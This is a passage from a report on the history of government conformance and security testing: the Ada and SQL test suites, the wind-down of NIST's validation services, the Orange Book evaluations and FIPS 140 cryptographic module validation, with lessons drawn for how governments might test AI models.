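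Ken Garlington, another user, wanted every bug found in the field to become a new test, as was the practice at his own company. Dewar thought this would make the official suite unmanageable. GNAT's private collection of such tests was already much larger than the entire ACVC. The public suite therefore set a common minimum, and the most thorough tests of any one compiler belonged to the company that sold it.

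### How NIST wound down its services

The closures began with the least popular services. NIST's *Notice of Termination of Validation Services for Five Federal Information Processing Standards* (1996) ended testing for Pascal, MUMPS (a language common in hospitals), and three standards for graphics and engineering drawings. The reasons it gave were that the federal standards were out of date, that conforming products were widely available, or that few or no vendors were asking for validation. It did not specify which reasons applied to which service.

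The next round affected much more important products and had a different reason. In April, NIST's *Notice of Termination of Validation Services for Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (1997) announced the end of SQL validation and proposed to stop testing COBOL, Fortran, POSIX and C. NIST had reorganised its computing laboratory and now wanted to focus on developing tests for emerging technologies "rather than the operation of software testing services". Agencies that still wanted validation could specify their own tests.

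After people objected, NIST postponed most of the closures. In October, its *Notice of Delayed Termination of Validation Services for Federal Information Processing Standards* (1997) extended POSIX testing by three months and most other services by up to a year, so that companies or other agencies could set up replacements. This came too late for SQL testing, which had ended in July. By May 1998, private COBOL and Fortran services were available, and a notice in the Federal Register (1998) set an early end date for NIST's own. The same notice closed two cryptographic services that nobody had used for several years. NIST kept its main program for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140, which still runs.

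| Validation service | End date | Main reason NIST gave |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal, MUMPS and three graphics and design standards | 21 November 1996 | Outdated standards, widely available products or low demand |
| SQL and one graphics file profile | 1 July 1997 | Move to emerging technologies |
| POSIX | 31 December 1997 | Move to emerging technologies |
| COBOL and Fortran | 7 June 1998 | Private services available |
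| Data authentication and key management | 7 June 1998 | No recent use |
| C | Planned for late 1998 | Move to emerging technologies |

Ada's history is separate because the Defense Department ran that program. In 1997 the department dropped its rule that programmers had to use Ada, and it requested no money for the Ada Joint Program Office for the next fiscal year. The office had an annual budget of about $4 million and was due to close in September 1998, according to Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998).

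### The warnings

Michael Gorman, a database consultant and the long-serving secretary of the US committee that standardised SQL, was the most persistent critic. He warned that agencies would have to create their own tests. In Route Fifty's *NIST draws fire to plans to halt testing*, he estimated that each SQL test would take two weeks and $4,000 to develop, so a set of 300 would cost about $1.2 million. Agencies might also alter the tests, in which case a pass at one agency would mean little at another. He added that certificates had reduced contract disputes because a vendor could produce one.

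The $1.2 million is probably too high for the existing tests, since NIST was giving those away on the internet. It is a better estimate of the cost of new tests as SQL grew. Mark Skall, who ran the NIST division responsible, promised that vendors and agencies could always come to it for the tests and for help using them, but he said that budgets were tightening and that it was time "to move on to more pertinent things".

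The largest database companies agreed with the critics. Wills, Saranga and colleagues (1997) wrote *The Role of NIST in SQL Standardization* on behalf of IBM, Informix, Oracle and Sybase, which together had more than 85% of the market. They asked NIST to keep developing SQL tests because customers would not trust a suite owned by vendors, and other possible owners might not be independent or might not last. They also feared that agencies without an official test would copy their requirements from one vendor's brochures and get locked in to that vendor.

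The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) similarly argued that a central office brought economies of scale, and that the benefits of Ada would shrink if every defence project had to maintain its own support. The council recommended $15 million for the Ada program in the year for which the defence department requested no money for the office.

### What happened to the abandoned suites

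The SQL tests stayed free, but their development ended with the 1996 version. According to NIST, that version could test SQL inside programs written in five languages. About six years later, Lane, a developer of the open-source database PostgreSQL, told a user that no newer suite existed and that NIST had never written tests for the more advanced parts of the 1992 standard. He doubted that this mattered much for a standard that was no longer changing.

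SQL did change, and a new standard came out in 1999. Gorman's *Is SQL a Real Standard Anymore?* (2001) reported a survey in which most vendors were adding the new kinds of feature, but the vast majority did not plan to follow the standard when they did so. The number of vendors on the SQL committee had also fallen. Gorman had predicted both changes in 1996, though he acknowledged that he could not show that the loss of testing had caused companies to leave. He had also predicted that databases would cost more, but he could not find the price records he needed to check.

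Peter Gulutzan, who wrote about SQL standards, concluded that some of the frozen SQL tests required a database to violate the standard, and in 2002 he invited others to refute his list. One reply, *Re: The NIST tests weren't standard SQL* (2002), came from Jarl Hermansson at the database maker Mimer, which had started using the tests years before. While the Ada program ran, its organisers reviewed such complaints and withdrew faulty tests, but SQL had no official maintainer to do this after NIST left.

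The Ada suite did better, although responsibility for it passed to the companies whose compilers it tested. Colonel John Hamilton, who had led the Ada office for part of 1997, worried that vendors would face questions they were "ill-equipped to deal with". An association of seven compiler companies and a standards centre at the Defense Department jointly paid for a new authority. Taft (1999) reported in *Re: Boeing 777 and Ada* that the authority had appointed a technical agent, Randy Brukardt, to maintain the tests and oversee validation. The authority also renamed the suite the Ada Conformity Assessment Test Suite (ACATS).

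An ISO standard, *Information technology — Programming languages — Ada*, limits how far the vendors can weaken the testing process by setting requirements for the authority, the laboratories, the test suite and the ways of running a test, including runs with a witness. The vendors also had a commercial reason to keep it rigorous. Many of their customers build aircraft controls, air traffic systems and satellites, and the Ada Information Clearinghouse's *Compilers and Conformity* points out that safety checks on such software are difficult if every compiler translates a different dialect.

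POSIX testing also continues at The Open Group, an industry standards body that certifies products and was updating its list of authorised test suites in February 2026. It gives the tests free to organisations that submit a product, and offers open-source projects a free twelve-month licence.

### Did the fees dry up, or had the products become good enough?

According to Shape of Code, the test suites lost their funding because too few vendors were left to cover the cost through validation fees. Many computer makers went out of business in the 1990s, and Micro Focus came to dominate COBOL. The 1993 list fits this explanation, since one of the COBOL compilers listed under Control Data Corporation was a Micro Focus product. So does NIST's complaint in 1996 about "few or no requests". But Shape of Code gives no figures for the fees or the number of vendors, and private companies were willing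 to take over COBOL and Fortran testing, so they at least expected to find customers.

NIST ended SQL testing because it wanted its staff to work on something else. Falling fees cannot explain the decision, since the companies behind most of a market worth more than $20 billion a year wanted the tests to continue. According to Gorman, a study commissioned by NIST had found that the program saved about $35 million and cost about $600,000. Even if the study overstated the savings several times over, they would still have been well above the cost.

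The other explanation is that products had become good enough to do without official tests. This is plausible for old, stable standards. In 1996, NIST cited the wide availability of conforming products, and Shape of Code argues that having fewer vendors made compilers more consistent, which is what users had wanted from validation. Wills and colleagues accepted that SQL had matured, but pointed out that vendors were about to extend it to images, video and other new kinds of data. Products were not yet consistent on those features, and Gorman's survey suggests that they did not become so.

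A third explanation is a rumour that the biggest database vendors eliminated the tests because they disliked their scores. It comes from a post on a PostgreSQL mailing list, *Re: features required for SQL 92 conformance* (2004), which offers no evidence beyond the writer's own account. Oracle and IBM had publicly asked NIST to keep the tests.

Changes in federal purchasing rules made all these services easier to close. A 1995 law directed agencies to use standards from voluntary industry bodies, and Congress replaced the older procurement law that had supported NIST's testing. NIST's *Proposed Withdrawal of Thirty-One Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) Publications* (November 1998) proposed to drop the federal standards for COBOL, Ada and POSIX. NIST had already stopped testing for COBOL and POSIX by then, so withdrawing those standards did not cause the closures. For Ada, the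 department stopped requiring the language before testing ended, and officials then described the office that validated Ada compilers as less crucial.

### What this means for a tool that depends on purchasing rules and fees

Vendors renew an expiring certificate only while someone requires a current one. Federal buyers required it because of a rule, and repealing that rule was easier than writing the tests had been. Ada certification continued after its rule ended because aircraft and satellite builders had their own reasons to want it. A government that plans to fund a test through purchasing requirements should therefore find out who would still ask for the results without those requirements.

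Fees are also a poor way to pay for new tests. Fee income rises with the number of products tested, but the work of updating a suite depends on how fast the technology changes. When a market shrinks to a few companies, income falls but the workload may not. An AI program would have this problem from the start, because only a handful of developers train the most advanced models. It would need either public money or high fees from each developer, and high fees would make it more dependent on the companies it tests.

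Inspect does not depend on fees, and no purchasing rule forces companies to adopt it. Its position is closer to that of the SQL suite, which had satisfied users and a small budget but belonged to an agency that could decide to spend the money elsewhere. AISI made that kind of decision when it cut the staffing of Inspect Evals. NIST gave the SQL vendors less than three months' formal notice and left them a free copy of the tests, with nobody in charge of correcting or extending them.

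## What happened when government staff did the evaluations themselves?

Each compiler test had a right answer, so the official who came to watch had little to decide. Rating the security of a whole operating system took much more judgement. In the 1980s the US government gave that work to its own staff and to people from research centres it funded. They used criteria that the Defense Department published in August 1983, which soon became known as the Orange Book because of their orange cover. The evaluators completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, before an international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the book.

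### The bargain behind the Orange Book

Early computers ran one job after another in a locked room. In the late 1960s many people began sharing one machine from separate terminals, and the armed forces needed to keep them from reading each other's secrets. The Air Force's airlift command, for example, wanted to handle occasional classified missions on a computer that staff without security clearances also used.

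The government first paid contractors to build secure systems, but funding for the most ambitious one collapsed in 1976. Officials came to believe they could not afford to build such systems, and computer companies saw no commercial demand for them. *New vistas on info-system security* (Ware, 1997) describes the deal the two sides reached in late 1980. Companies would develop secure operating systems at their own expense, and the government would evaluate them for free. Once a product passed, the company could sell it to any agency without further checks.

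In 1981 the Defense Department set up what became the National Computer Security Center inside the National Security Agency (NSA). Two insiders have written histories of its work. Steven Lipner, who reviewed the center's criteria before publication and later led secure software development at Microsoft, wrote *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). Marvin Schaefer, the center's chief scientist, wrote *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* They worked on different sides of the process but agree on much of what went wrong.

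### The ratings from C1 to A1

Products could earn one of six ratings, and those that qualified for none got a D. The C classes require discretionary control, in which the owner of a file decides who may read it. The B classes add mandatory control, in which the system labels each file, for example as Secret, and enforces rules that the owner cannot override. The table gives the main additions at each class and Lipner's counts of completed evaluations, which include repeat evaluations of new versions and a few databases and network products.

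| Class | Main additions to the class before | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Identify users and let them control access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | Log security events so that individuals are accountable, and clear old data from storage before reuse | 32 |
| B1 | Label data by sensitivity and enforce mandatory rules | 28 |
| B2 | Apply the rules to everything programs can reach, and deal with hidden channels, such as signalling through the amount of free disk space | 6 |
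| B3 | Confine security to a separate core that is simple enough to analyse | 5 |
| A1 | Verify the design of that core mathematically | 4 |

Each rating covered both a product's features and assurance, meaning the evaluators' confidence that the features worked and that nobody could get around them. An A1 product had the same features as a B3 product but stronger evidence behind them.

Some people at MITRE, a research organisation that advised the government, wanted developers to choose requirements from a menu to suit each use. Roger Schell, deputy director of the Computer Security Center, objected that purchasing officers could not judge between competing technical designs and needed a simple ranking. Schell won the argument. He also wanted a real product as an example of each class in the ranking. The first public draft, in May 1982, included these examples, but later drafts left them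 out.

### How the requirements grew

One of those examples was RACF, an IBM product that controlled access to files on its mainframes. The draft listed it under C2, but in 1984 the center rated it C1, and no other product ever received that rating. Schaefer blames the lower rating on a feature that let customers turn off the security log to make the machine faster. Lipner instead recalls that RACF could leave data from deleted files in new ones. IBM's engineers thought that preventing this would slow the system too much.

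RACF's rating was based on a requirement in the Orange Book, not a rule the evaluators had invented. Lipner accepts that anyone who read the book should have seen the problem with deleted files, and a competing product, ACF2, included the protection and earned a C2 at about the same time. But vendors had relied on the examples, and without them the evaluators had only the text to guide them.

The text was less clear than its authors thought. They had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary, but other people did the evaluations. The C2 rules covered "named objects" such as files and programs, but it was unclear whether these included the channels through which two running programs exchange messages. It was also unclear whether the rules on logging in applied to operators who worked beside the machine and could pick up its printouts. When evaluators asked the authors what a term meant,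 the authors often disagreed.

In 1985 the center opened an online forum where evaluators and vendors could discuss such questions, and by 2000 it had more than 2,500 entries. Most were technical, but some from the mid- and late 1980s were hostile. One entry from March 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security", a definition that a vendor could not design a product to meet.

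The center treated its formal interpretations like case law, so that later evaluations would be consistent with earlier ones. Each interpretation went through rounds of proposal, comment and revision that took weeks, months or even years. Meanwhile, a vendor might be waiting to choose between two designs, and the evaluators could not safely advise it until the process ended. Schaefer writes that interpretations always seemed to add requirements, a pattern people at the center called "criteria creep".

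The obvious remedy was to revise the Orange Book, but the center's leaders refused to change it after August 1983 because they were trying to get every military service and agency to accept it. The Department of Defense (1985) issued it as a department-wide standard in December of that year. Schaefer describes having to defend criteria that he and his colleagues knew were flawed.

Evaluators also began to demand more documentation. The Orange Book required a user's guide, an administrator's manual, records of testing and a limited description of the design for C2. By the mid-1980s evaluators wanted detailed design documents as well, because they said they could not understand the products without them. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the programmers.

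The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) explains that evaluators had to rely on indirect evidence, such as design documents and careful development practices, because nobody could test a complex system exhaustively and mathematical methods could not yet check finished code all the way through. But the evidence evaluators asked for at C2 went well beyond the written criteria, and vendors thought it excessive for products of ordinary commercial quality.

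### Ratings that arrived too late

Few people in the United States had experience with secure operating systems, and many of those who did preferred building them to evaluating them. The center and its contractors hired recent computer science graduates, and vendors complained that the evaluators knew less than the developers they were judging. Senior staff had hoped evaluators would suggest solutions to design problems, but they rarely did, partly because a vendor might treat a government official's advice as a contractual instruction.

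By 1990 the center was completing about five evaluations a year, according to the National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of the same 1991 study. A member of the center's staff told the committee, "We don't speed things up." Ratings often came out after a newer version had replaced the product. Some vendors cancelled projects because the hardware had become obsolete during the evaluation. The center eventually created a way to carry a rating over to new versions without repeating the full evaluation, but at first it applied only to the lower rating classes.

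Some buyers, including the NSA itself, adopted products that had not finished evaluation. The database company Sybase began work on a secure product in 1985 and released it in February 1990, when the center was still reviewing its criteria for databases. The Air Force had already adopted it for a system that tracked airlift around the world. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, recalls helping to build a machine for the NSA that passed email between classified and unclassified networks. The developers designed it for A1 and expected the NSA to pay for the evaluation, but the agency was not set up to do so. The machine never completed the process, and the NSA adopted it anyway because the agency accepted the developers' case that the machine was secure.

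### "C2 by '92"

The center had expected vendors to start at C2 and move up. Its staff called B1 "training wheels" for the more secure systems they wanted. But by 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had reached B2 or higher. Digital Equipment cancelled an evaluation of a high-security system that year because it thought the market was too small. IBM had built a B2 version of the operating system Xenix, then gave it to a security consultancy and stopped marketing it.

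By then the government had turned to a more modest goal. The *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987), issued by the NTISSC, a federal committee on information security, set a minimum level of protection for computer systems run by executive agencies and their contractors. In practice, multiuser systems with classified or sensitive information needed C2 features within five years, hence the slogan "C2 by '92".

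The center completed 20 evaluations from 1984 to 1990 and 56 from 1991 to 1998. Lipner believes the policy worked because most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, and agencies would have found it hard to buy one without that rating. But the center had completed only 30 of the 76 evaluations by the end of 1992, and it completed the most in a single year, 17, in 1994, two years after the deadline.

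Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above, and several of those were repeat evaluations of SCOMP and the Xenix system. The total at B1 rose from 4 by 1990 to 28 by 1998. Lipner warns that repeats also exaggerate this increase, and few customers used the mandatory controls they received.

A C2 rating could also be so narrow that it covered only a setup few offices would have wanted to use. *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* (Schneier, 2001) points out that the Windows NT rating applied only to a computer with no network connection and no removable media.

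Government buyers did not support the program consistently. The National Academies' committee found that only 13 of the 30 federal requests for bids it reviewed from 1989 required products to follow security standards from the center or NIST. An Air Force purchasing office dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no product met it. After Multics earned its B2 rating, another purchasing officer refused to let the Air Force ask for that class because only one product could qualify. Other agencies asked for too much, demanding A1 where B1 would have been enough. At least one asked for A2, a class removed from the criteria because it was beyond the technology of the time.

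### Why did customers not want mandatory controls?

Mandatory rules have to stop people from opening files above their clearance and stop a program that has read a secret file from copying its contents into an ordinary one. The second restriction protects against malicious programs, but it can make everyday work very awkward.

The Pentagon had seen the problem with an earlier system, ADEPT-50, during the Vietnam War. When someone created a file, the system gave it the highest security level of any file that person had opened in the session and limited access to people who could open all of those files. Often nobody else could read the new file, and sometimes its creator could not reopen it.

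Later research for the Navy similarly found that a system that followed the standard mathematical model of mandatory control was almost unusable for email at several levels of secrecy. Designers could make such systems workable by exempting trusted programs from the rules, but the exemptions weakened the guarantee that was supposed to justify the inconvenience.

Businesses had less reason to put up with this. Ware observes that almost nobody from business or civilian agencies took part in the workshops that produced the criteria. The criteria were designed to counter a well-funded foreign enemy, whereas companies worried more about dishonest employees, vandals and everyday mistakes. Banks cared more about someone altering a transaction than about someone reading it, and the Orange Book had little to offer them. The National Research Council noted that a product designed around commercial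 rules for preventing improper changes might not qualify for any rating.

### Did ordinary products become more secure?

Commercial systems gained security features. According to the National Academies, most had none in 1980, but by 1990 a significant number let users control access to their files. Most major vendors later sought C2 ratings, and access controls and logging are now common. Ware also credits the criteria with encouraging better software engineering, and the center's evaluators found technical faults in Multics and SCOMP that the developers then corrected.

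It is unclear how much of this would have happened anyway. RACF and its competitors grew out of the spread of shared computers in the 1970s, so some customers wanted access control before the Orange Book existed. Lipner leaves the question open, though he concludes that the program did more harm than good overall. C2 plausibly made these features standard sooner and across more vendors, but there is no comparable market without the program to check this against.

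The features did not make products hard to attack. When independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better than others. In 2014 the US body that had taken over the center's role announced that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost and switched to tests of specific features.

### Was government staffing the problem?

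Some of the failures came from the government's role. The center served the NSA's national security clients first and had too few staff for everyone else. It did not evaluate foreign products, which encouraged other countries to create their own criteria. American companies then had to be evaluated twice to sell at home and abroad. Known mistakes also stayed in the text because changes needed agreement across the Defense Department.

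Private evaluators would also have faced the vague wording and the shortage of experts. In the first years of the Common Criteria, private laboratories did much of the testing, but evaluations still involved extensive design documents and frequent interpretations. This suggests that using government staff as evaluators was not the main cause of these problems, although government agencies supervised the laboratories.

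Rewarding the wrong things was a separate mistake that faster evaluations would not have fixed. With more evaluators, the center could have rated more B2 products, but customers would still have disliked mandatory controls. The criteria also did not account for the growth of networks. As of 1991, the center had not evaluated any of the rated computers with network software, so connecting one to a network voided its evaluation.

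### What this history may mean for AI

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, cybersecurity expert Stewart Baker calls security standards and testing "at best a partial success" but still the closest thing to an answer that anyone has found. He expects the reasons for their failures to reveal a lot about how AI safety standards will succeed and fail. Microsoft, which published the paper, develops AI models that governments test, so it has an interest in which lessons governments learn. However, Schaefer's account from inside the center supports the broad criticism, so the case does not depend on Microsoft.

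Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* also reports Baker's point that early design choices reflect their time and are hard to undo later. The Orange Book was written for a single mainframe in a guarded building. When networks spread, the center published a separate guide for them, but its rules for combining rated products into a secure system were not very useful.

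AI evaluators could make a similar mistake by testing models only in isolation. A company may connect a model to email, databases and other agents, giving the model more ways to cause harm than it had in the test. Microsoft recommends testing both models and the systems built from them. A government following this advice would need to maintain tests of realistic systems as well as a harness that can run the latest model.

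AISI can more easily avoid the center's trouble with interpretations because it develops its harness and runs tests in the same institute. A tester with a question can often ask the person who wrote the code. Outside laboratories that use the same tools will need written answers, and someone with the authority to correct the instructions when those answers reveal errors in them.

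## How does cryptographic validation work, and what does it catch?

When NIST closed most of its software testing services in 1997 and 1998, it kept the one for cryptographic modules. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs messages and manages keys inside a larger product, such as a phone, a smart card or a web server. NIST and Canada's cyber security agency have run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) together since 1995. Federal agencies have a strong reason to buy validated modules because, under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), data protected by unvalidated cryptography counts as unencrypted.

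Under the Orange Book, government staff and their contractors did the evaluations. In the CMVP, a NIST server checks the algorithms, private laboratories test the rest of the module, and government staff review the laboratories' reports.

### From the vendor to the certificate

The vendor first draws a boundary around the module, and FIPS 140 applies to whatever is inside. A company that sells an encrypted drive might include the chip that encrypts the data and leave out the program in which the customer types a password. The vendor also chooses a security level from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest, and hires a laboratory from the government's accredited list.

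The laboratory works from a document called the derived test requirements, now an ISO standard that NIST amends. It breaks FIPS 140 into assertions, statements that must be true of the module. For each assertion, it lists the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must carry out. For example, a module must be able to report its version. In simplified form, the vendor documents the command that does this, and the tester runs it and checks that the output matches the version under test. The Orange Book's evaluators had to work out much of this for themselves.

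Testers also read the module's documents and source code. If the module has a protective case, they may try to get through it. NIST's suggested tools include utility knives, dentist's picks, a heat gun and a hammer. A laboratory is not allowed to test a module that it helped design or has a financial interest in.

If the module fails a test, the laboratory tells the vendor, the vendor corrects the fault, and the laboratory tests again. NIST penalises laboratories for submitting modules that do not conform, so most failures never reach the government. The public list shows only products that eventually passed.

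The laboratory records its results in Web Cryptik, a program that NIST supplies, and sends the report to NIST and the Canadian agency. Reviewers reply with questions, and the laboratory consults the vendor and resubmits until the reviewers have no more comments. NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed 181 modules in this process on 30 November 2026.

NIST then publishes a certificate that gives the module's version, the configurations the laboratory tested and the laboratory's name. A full validation normally lasts five years. It covers only the code the laboratory tested, so a patched version needs its own validation, according to NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs*. If someone later finds a flaw, the two agencies and the laboratory investigate. The agencies can revoke the certificate, add a warning to it or leave it unchanged.

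### Who pays?

The vendor pays the laboratory, and the laboratory pays NIST. NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) explains that the laboratory and NIST each charge for their own part of the work. Laboratories set their own prices. In 2026, NIST charges a cost recovery fee of $16,000 for a full submission at Level 1, rising to $19,000 at Level 4, while Canada charges nothing. NIST's Level 1 fee was $8,000 in late 2019.

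NIST starts its review only after the laboratory pays, and it does not refund the fee once the review begins, so it earns no more by approving a module than by rejecting it. It can also charge an extra $3,000 to $4,000 when a full submission takes longer to review because it is complex or poorly prepared, which gives laboratories a reason to prepare their submissions carefully.

The compiler services also charged vendors fees, and they closed. The CMVP has a much wider market because almost every product that handles sensitive data contains cryptography. By 2011 it had validated modules from more than 350 vendors. The program still depends on a purchasing rule, but the rule covers enough products for fees to support a steady service.

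### How a NIST server tests an algorithm

Before a module can be certified, its algorithms, which are published procedures such as the encryption standard AES, have to pass tests in a separate program, the Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP). According to the documentation for BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library, testing used to involve emailing zip files of test data, and the files inside all had slightly different formats. NIST replaced the emails with a server and a standard way to communicate with it, the Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol (ACVP).

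Suppose a vendor wants to validate SHA-256. This algorithm is a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a fingerprint of 64 hexadecimal digits. A test would go like this:

1. The laboratory's software tells the server that the product supports SHA-256 and gives the message lengths it accepts.
2. The server generates messages to match. One might be the three letters "abc".
3. The product hashes each message, and the laboratory's software returns the results. For "abc" the correct fingerprint begins ba7816bf and ends f20015ad.
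4. The server compares the results with the correct ones and returns a verdict.

The message "abc" is too short to reveal many mistakes in a SHA-256 implementation. SHA-256 processes messages in blocks of 64 bytes and adds at least 9 bytes to each message for a marker and a record of its length. A 55-byte message fills one block exactly, but a 56-byte message needs a second. If a programmer forgot the second block, the product would give the right answer for "abc" and every other message up to 55 bytes, but fail at 56. A server that tests many lengths will find this mistake quickly.

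NIST's *ACVP Protocol* (2024) calls each of these inputs a test case and groups similar cases. An archived NIST page describes three kinds of test for block ciphers such as AES, which encrypt data in fixed-size chunks.

A known-answer test uses fixed inputs whose correct outputs NIST has published. Its designers can choose inputs that exercise each part of the algorithm, so a failure helps the programmer find the fault. A multi-block test checks that the product correctly links the chunks of a longer message.

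A Monte Carlo test runs the algorithm repeatedly, using earlier outputs to make later inputs. For example, starting from 5 and repeatedly applying the rule "multiply by 3, add 7 and keep the last two digits" should give 22, 73, 26, 85, 62 and 93. A faulty product might be right for every number except 26, which it turns into 86 instead of 85. A test that tried only the number 5 would miss the fault. In the chain, though, the product continues from 86 to 65 and then to 2, so its final answer is 2 instead of 93. Because one rare mistake changes every later result, the tester can detect it by comparing only a few values. NIST's version for block ciphers has 400 cases, each with its own starting values.

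No server could try every input. AES with its shortest key has 2²⁵⁶ combinations of key and data block, a number with 78 digits. The tests work because programming mistakes usually affect many inputs, or inputs at predictable places such as the edge of a block. The tests would be much less likely to catch a programmer who deliberately made the product misbehave for one secret input.

### What the server does not see

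NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* describes this testing as "entirely black-box" because the server receives only the product's answers. Vendors do not have to give NIST their code, and the same server can test a smart card or a data centre. A tester from the laboratory runs or witnesses the official tests to make sure that the answers come from the product.

Correct answers also do not prove that a product follows every rule in an algorithm's standard. For example, one common way of using AES requires that the product never use the same starting value twice with the same key. The server can check that the product encrypts correctly with a given starting value, but that does not show how the product will choose the next one. NIST makes the laboratory responsible for checking rules like this.

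A module's source of random numbers needs a separate review. If the source is poor, an attacker may be able to guess the module's keys even though its encryption is correct. NIST has run a process for reviewing these sources since 2022. Vendors submit evidence that includes raw data from the source, and two government reviewers read the accompanying report. The review can delay a module that has passed everything else. In 2026 Geomys, which maintains a cryptographic module for the programming language Go, had an algorithm certificate and had finished functional testing, but could not submit its report until NIST certified the randomness source.

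### A government test tool that others help to run

ACVP is an example of test software that a government writes and operates. NIST maintains the servers and decides which answers are correct. It offers anyone a free demonstration server for practice, but lets only accredited laboratories use the server that leads to certificates.

Because the protocol is public, companies can write software to automate their side of the testing instead of waiting for a government team to support their product. Google's BoringSSL team built a tool to fetch the tests and run them. Another program, *ACVP Proxy*, saves the test inputs from NIST's server in one file and sends back a second file with the product's answers.

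NIST has found the human part of the process harder to speed up. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, by Celi, Calis and colleagues, describes work to automate the review of whole modules as well.

### How many flaws did testing catch?

NIST has twice published figures high enough to suggest that the program was useful. In 2002 the program's director, Annabelle Lee, reported that 80 of 164 modules submitted for testing (49%) had security flaws. These flaws involved physical security, random number generation or key handling, according to Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT*. Of 332 algorithm implementations, 88 (27%) had security flaws. Comparing outputs should catch an incorrect algorithm, but finding weak physical protection takes a person with tools.

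NIST's *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* reports that 61% of the cryptographic modules tested in 2011 had flaws, which vendors corrected during testing. The figure came from statistics the testing laboratories supplied every quarter. NIST concluded that without the program, the government would have had less than a 50% chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography.

These are the program's own numbers, and NIST had an interest in showing that its testing was worthwhile. It did not report how serious the flaws were. An error that exposes every key and a weak seal on a case might each count as one flawed module. NIST's conclusion also assumes that vendors would have sold the products without fixing the flaws, although some would have found the problems in their own tests or after a customer complained.

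The vendors knew that a laboratory would test their modules, which could have affected the figures in either direction. Some probably prepared carefully, so modules that nobody planned to test may have been worse. Others may have sent in unfinished work and used the laboratory for final quality control, so the figures may overstate the problems that would otherwise have reached customers. The increase from 49% to 61% does not show that modules became worse, because the 2002 survey covered products tested under an earlier version of the standard.

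Even with these doubts, the figures are better evidence of benefit than any from the compiler program or the Orange Book. Laboratories found security flaws in about half the modules that companies were ready to submit, and the companies had to fix the flaws before getting a certificate.

There is no comparable figure for today's products. In its 2025 manual, NIST said it could not collect these statistics in the old way after moving to FIPS 140-3 and new reporting tools, and that it was reconsidering its methods. A new count of the flaws laboratories record in official tests would also miss any that vendors had already found and fixed using NIST's free practice server.

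### The USB drives

In early 2010, news spread that the German security company SySS had found a way into encrypted USB drives from SanDisk, Verbatim and Kingston. At least three of the affected models had FIPS 140-2 certificates. The drives' 256-bit AES encryption was sound.

The weakness was in how the drives were unlocked. A program on the user's computer checked the password and, if it was right, sent the drive a string of characters that told it to decrypt the data. Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* explains that this string did not depend on the password. SySS wrote a tool that made the program send the string even when the password was wrong, which unlocked the drive.

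NIST at first attributed the fault to the software on the computer, not to the module it had certified. If so, the flaw was outside the tested boundary, and the laboratory could have done its work correctly. A customer could fairly reply that the drive itself had accepted an unlocking command that did not depend on the password. The companies issued software updates. At the time of the report, NIST had not revoked the certificates but was considering whether to change its process.

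Vendors still leave important code outside the boundary. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* examines public FIPS records and finds modules that depend on a program called U-Boot to check their software when they start. Researchers at the security company Binarly found flaws in the code U-Boot uses to prepare data for that check, though the mathematics was sound. The essay's author advises Binarly, which sells analysis of such code, but anyone can check the records the argument relies on.

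Narrow boundaries are a problem in other certification schemes too. Patel (2026) draws in *SoK* on work as an evaluator in a US laboratory that tested products under the Common Criteria. Patel writes that a product can earn a certificate even if its most-used features were outside the boundary and nobody examined them. Buyers rarely check what the boundary covered.

### ROCA

RSA is a method of encrypting and signing data in which each user has a public key and a private one. The public key contains a very large number made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who works out the primes can calculate the private key, but finding them is impractical if they are large and random.

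*ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) found that chips made by the German company Infineon did not choose their primes randomly enough. The numbers were prime, but a shortcut for finding them quickly gave them all a common structure, which made the public number far easier to factor. An attacker needed only the public key. Breaking a 2048-bit key, a common size at the time, would take at most about 141 years on one processor core, but the work is easy to split among many computers, and renting them would cost $20,000 to $40,000. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be a hundred or a thousand times higher. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) lists electronic identity cards and some uses of Microsoft's disk encryption among the affected technologies.

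The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices with FIPS 140-2 certificates and in others certified to a high level under the Common Criteria. It was inside the boundary, in a property the tests did not measure. NIST's *ACVP RSA* (2024) includes tests of key generation, but checking that each number is prime and has the right length cannot show that the numbers have too much in common.

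To see why, suppose a chip had a simpler flaw of the same kind and produced only primes that end in 7. Each public key, the product of two such primes, would look normal on its own but would always end in 9. With good random primes, only about a quarter of public keys end in 9, so the chance of ten in a row doing so is about one in a million. Someone could therefore spot the fault from ten keys but not from one. Nemec and colleagues did something similar, using more advanced statistics on a large number of keys from smart cards, without having to take a chip apart or read its code.

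Human experts had missed the flaw as well. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* states that Germany's information security agency had certified the function, and that nobody discovered a mathematical weakness during certification. Infineon had an incentive to stress this, since it spreads the blame. But there is no public evidence that a laboratory carried out a required test badly, and it is more likely that nobody had thought to require a test that would have caught the flaw.

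### Minerva and TPM-Fail

Some products produce correct answers but leak secrets through how long they take. In *Minerva*, Jančár, Sedláček and colleagues found such a leak in the certified Athena IDProtect smart card and in five software libraries.

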